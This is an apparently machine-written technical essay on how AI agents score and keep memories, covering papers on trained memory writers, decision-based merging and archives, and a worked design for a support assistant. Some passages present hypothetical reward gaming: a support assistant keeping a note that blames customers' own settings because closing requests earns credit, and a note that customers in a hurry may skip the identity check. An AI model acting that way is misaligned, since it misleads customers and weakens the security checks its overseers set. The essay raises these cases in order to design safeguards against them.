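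Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), whose paper is also called *Learning What to Remember*, train the model that writes the memory. This model reads a scientific paper in pieces of 1,024 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens. A second model, which they don't train, uses the memory and the current piece to list the paper's methods, tasks, datasets and metrics and the links between them. The grade comes from comparing this list with an answer key.

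A good grade doesn't prove that the latest rewrite was good, because the memory may already have contained the useful facts. Their method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization, therefore compares the memory before and after each rewrite, on the current piece and on all later ones:

$$\text{gain}_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

$F_{t,j}$ is the grade on piece $j$ with the memory from step $t$. Suppose two pieces remain, and their grades would be 0.6 and 0.5 with the old memory and 0.6 and 0.8 with the new one. The credit for the rewrite is 0.3, the increase in the total from 1.1 to 1.4. Training also counts the gains from later rewrites, since each one builds on the memory before it.

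Training cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false items, rose from 37.8 to 51.3 for the items and from 15.5 to 26.5 for the links. Without any memory the scores were 40.0 and 18.0, slightly higher than with the untrained model's notes. Training took about 27 GPU-hours and needed an answer key for every paper. The trained model's notes also helped five other models that read them, without further training.

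The writer's prompt describes the extraction task, which indicates what kind of facts the reader will need. The kitchen agent had no such description on Monday. The memories written from this prompt are narrow. For a paper on detecting objects in images, the memory listed the method, the metric, the task and one dataset, but left out how the algorithm works. This memory is ideal for the extraction task but would be useless to someone who wants to reimplement the algorithm.

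*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies a different test. For a given request, an agent with limited memory may treat two histories as the same only if one action is close to the best for both. Let $\Delta(h, a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the best action for history $h$. The agent can merge a group of histories $C$ if

$$\min_a \max_{h \in C} \Delta(h, a) \le \varepsilon$$

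where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss the designer will accept.

Suppose the kitchen agent has to choose a sealant. If nobody has an allergy, epoxy is worth 1 and silicone 0.8. If an owner gets a rash, epoxy is worth 0 and silicone 0.8. Choosing silicone in both cases loses 0.2 in the first and nothing in the second, while choosing epoxy in both loses 0.8 in the second. Silicone is therefore the best shared choice, but its worst loss of 0.2 exceeds an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, so the agent has to remember the rash to distinguish the two histories.

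The paper's system, DeMem, has a fixed number of memory slots and separates histories when its data show that they require different actions. On LoCoMo, it recovered 83% of the needed evidence, compared with 66% for retrieval by description within the same budget. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.911 overall and the next-best system scored 0.888, a small lead given that both had standard deviations of about 0.04. In the theoretical version, the agent has to try actions repeatedly to learn their value, which would be unacceptable in the case of epoxy and an allergic owner. The benchmark version instead looks for conflicts between possible answers.

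### A bad objective makes a bad selector

The result of the sealant example changes if the agent earns credit only for a low price. Epoxy is then worth 1 and silicone 0.8, whether or not anyone has an allergy. Choosing epoxy loses no credit in either case, so the agent can merge the two histories and forget the rash. The method is working correctly by a standard that leaves out the owner's health.

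Every score based on usefulness has this limit. Suppose the support assistant's software counts a request as a success when the assistant closes it. The note "Tell customers that the fault is in their own settings" may help the assistant close many requests and so get a high Memory Worth. A writer trained with the same measure would learn to keep such notes.

A score based on outcomes could make an unwanted aim last longer than a one-time rating would, because each session in which the aim appears to succeed adds support for the score. None of these papers tested this. The best protection is a measure of success that the agent cannot easily meet without succeeding at the task, such as whether the customer comes back with the same problem. Independent evidence also helps, as it did with inflated self-grades.

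### A scorer that cannot see the agent's goals

Rating each note in a separate call that contains only that note removes the most direct influence of the agent's goal on the score, but the note's wording and the scorer's training can still affect it. This method requires one short call per note. It works better for notes whose importance is clear out of context, so the note about the rash should score well, but the one about the location of a settings file may not.

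*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it has to choose memories without context. The system in the experiment keeps every observation in an archive. For each question, a language model selects the relevant facts and identifies those that newer ones have replaced. With GPT-5.6 Luna, hiding the question from the selecting model lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 77.9% on one set of questions, from 93.6% to 82.1% on another and from 74.0% to 56.0% on a third.

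These losses of 11.5 to 18 points come from hiding the current question, so they don't measure the effect of hiding an agent's wider goal from an importance scorer. The results do suggest leaving the goal out of the lasting score and using it in retrieval instead. If the current request affects only which notes enter one prompt, the next session still starts from the full archive. Li and Li's version takes a lot of computation for a large store, because a model has to go through the history again for every question.

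### Fixed rules and human review

A rule can keep every allergy that a user mentions, stop the agent from writing standing instructions, or delete session logs after 90 days. Such rules take almost no compute, but they favour the categories that the designer foresaw. For example, a rule that protects allergies won't protect a note about a building permit that expires in June. Where a rule can cover everything of value, it may work better than a model's judgement, as storing every example did in Continual-ARC.

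People can handle cases that no rule covers, but they are slow. If a support assistant writes 2,000 notes a week and a reviewer spends a minute on each, the reviews take more than 33 hours. Simsek suggests human review as one option when a memory's score falls below the low-value threshold. Reviewing only those memories limits the work but misses harmful notes with high scores, so reviewers should also see notes that would change how the agent treats everyone.

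A random sample shows how often the system makes mistakes. In *MEMOIR*, auditors found no lost information in 100 merges that had passed the system's checks. With a sample of that size, the true loss rate could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level. Reviewers who see only a note tend to favour what looks important to people. Showing them the requests that retrieved the note helps them judge how useful it is.

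### Keeping what the score rejects

An archive reduces the harm from a bad score. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent replace long tool results in its prompt with short notes during a session. The agent chooses results it has already read and writes the notes itself. The software stores each exact original and puts a reference to it beside the note. The agent can use the reference to restore the original. It can't remove the user's messages this way.

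In Franke's main test, GLM-5.3 Flash had to repair a failing online checkout and then do an unrelated programming task. It did this once with the archive and once with everything kept in the prompt.

| | Everything kept | With archive |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the last prompt, in tokens | 912,492 | 231,951 |
| Estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28 to $1.44 |
| Time, in seconds | 1,730 | 2,025 |
| Tests passed on the main task | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

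The agent replaced 26 results, about 2.2 million characters in all, with notes totalling 9,709 characters. It never asked for an original back, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would notice that it needed one. The run without the archive also received a single result of almost 2.5 million characters, so part of the difference may be luck. In a task to build an application, the archive saved nothing. In an earlier design task, it cut token use by 63%, but the work scored 4 out of 12, compared with 6 without it.

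These tests concern one session's prompt, but old versions are just as valuable in a lasting memory store. *MoM* (2026) describes 140 cases in which an agent recorded where an object was, accepted a mistaken update, and later learned that the update was wrong. Nobody repeated the original location, so the agent had to get it from the store. A store that kept old versions recovered the original location every time, and the same store without them never did.

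The agent also needs to know that something is missing. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), software deleted half of a coding agent's tool output. When it removed scattered tokens without a notice, 67 runs got stuck in loops, partly because the agent mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. When it removed whole turns and left a notice, 8 runs got stuck. The two methods also deleted pieces of different sizes, so the notice may explain only some of the improvement.

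An archive also preserves things that should be deleted, such as a customer's personal data. Deleting the original record may not be enough, because information spreads into summaries and plans once an agent has read it, as *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a claim in a user's profile that stays active after the software has removed the conversation it came from. A developer can trace these copies only if each note records its sources.

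### A worked choice for a support assistant

| What assigns the score | What it needs | Main cost | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, once | The note and often the current task | Up to one model call per note | Whatever seems important at the time |
| Success totals, Simsek | A reliable record of outcomes | Judging each outcome | Notes used in easy tasks or beside good notes |
| Shared words, *MEMOIR* | The agent's answers | About 7 milliseconds per answer | Notes that the agent repeats |
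| Learned weights, Chen and Cheng | Past sessions with labels | Labelling | Features of notes that past users needed |
| Trained writer, Tang and colleagues | An answer key | Labelling and training | Facts that the training task rewards |
| Effect on decisions, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* | The value of different actions | Learning those values | Differences that change the rewarded action |
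| A scorer without the goal | Only the note | One short model call per note | Notes that look important out of context |
| Fixed rules | A list of categories | Writing and updating the list | Categories the designer foresaw |
| A human reviewer | The note and its uses | Staff time | What looks important to people |

Suppose a software company's assistant handles 500 support requests a day. It remembers company policies, facts about customers, workarounds for faults and its own conclusions about how to do the job. Losing a workaround wastes some time, but a bad general conclusion can affect every customer, so different kinds of memory can use different scorers.

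Company policies and security checks should have no score. Staff write them, the software loads them into every session, and the assistant can't edit them. When a customer states a fact about their own account, a fixed rule can likewise keep it for as long as the company's privacy policy allows and retrieve it whenever that customer writes.

Workarounds and other notes get a first rating from a separate model call that sees neither the current request nor the assistant's instructions. The prompt should ask what future support sessions are likely to need. The software then updates the rating with results:

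$$\text{score} = \frac{10\,r + s}{10 + n}$$

Here $r$ is the first rating on a scale from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of requests in which the assistant used the note, and $s$ is how many of those succeeded. The 10 gives the first rating as much weight as ten requests, and is a starting point that the company should adjust. The formula adapts a version of Memory Worth that Simsek tested with a neutral starting value. If the note about five-day refunds has a first rating of 0.6, its score rises to 0.70 after 8 successes in 10 requests and falls to 0.45 after 12 successes in 30. A note that the assistant has not yet used keeps its first rating.

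The software should rank each note only against others for the same type of request. Otherwise a good workaround for server failures would rank below a trivial note about passwords, because the assistant resolves 30% of server failures and 90% of password requests. The first ratings for each type should also average close to that type's success rate, so that new notes start on equal terms with old ones.

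A request should count as a success if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within a week, and staff should check a sample of the answers. To separate the effects of notes that always appear together, the developer can replay old requests with one note removed, which avoids experimenting on customers. Replaying 20 requests with and without each of the 50 most-used notes takes 2,000 runs. Until such tests show that the score helps, it should have a small weight in retrieval, such as LangChain's default of 0.15.

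A note whose score falls below 0.4 after at least ten uses moves from the normal search to an archive, and a short notice takes its place. Notes are permanently deleted only under the privacy policy or at a customer's request, never because of a low score. A person must approve any note in which the assistant draws a conclusion about customers in general or relaxes a check, whatever the note's score.

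| Event | What to log |
|---|---|
| First rating | The note's source, the full rating prompt, the model and its version, and the rating |
| Change of score | The old and new scores, the request, its outcome, and who or what judged the outcome |
| Retrieval | The request, the notes that reached the prompt, the ten that came closest to reaching it, and each one's recency, relevance and importance |
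| Archiving or merging | The rule or person responsible, the score at the time, the location of the original, and any notes derived from it |
| Recovery from the archive | The request that needed the note, and whether the note changed the answer |
| Permanent erasure | The note's identifier, the reason, the date, and which derived notes the software also erased |

The logs should include near misses because they show when a low score kept a needed note out of the prompt. The logs should refer to notes and customers' messages by identifier and store the text in one separate place. Otherwise, erasing a customer's data from the memory store would leave copies in the logs.

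Suppose the assistant helps a customer who is locked out an hour before a deadline, and then writes "Customers in a hurry prefer to skip the identity check." The separate scorer might rate this highly because it reads like a lasting fact about customers. Results could raise the score further, since people who skip the check get back into their accounts and don't ask for help again. The approval rule should stop the note. If it doesn't, the retrieval log will list every request in which the note reached the prompt, and staff can check those accounts for intruders.
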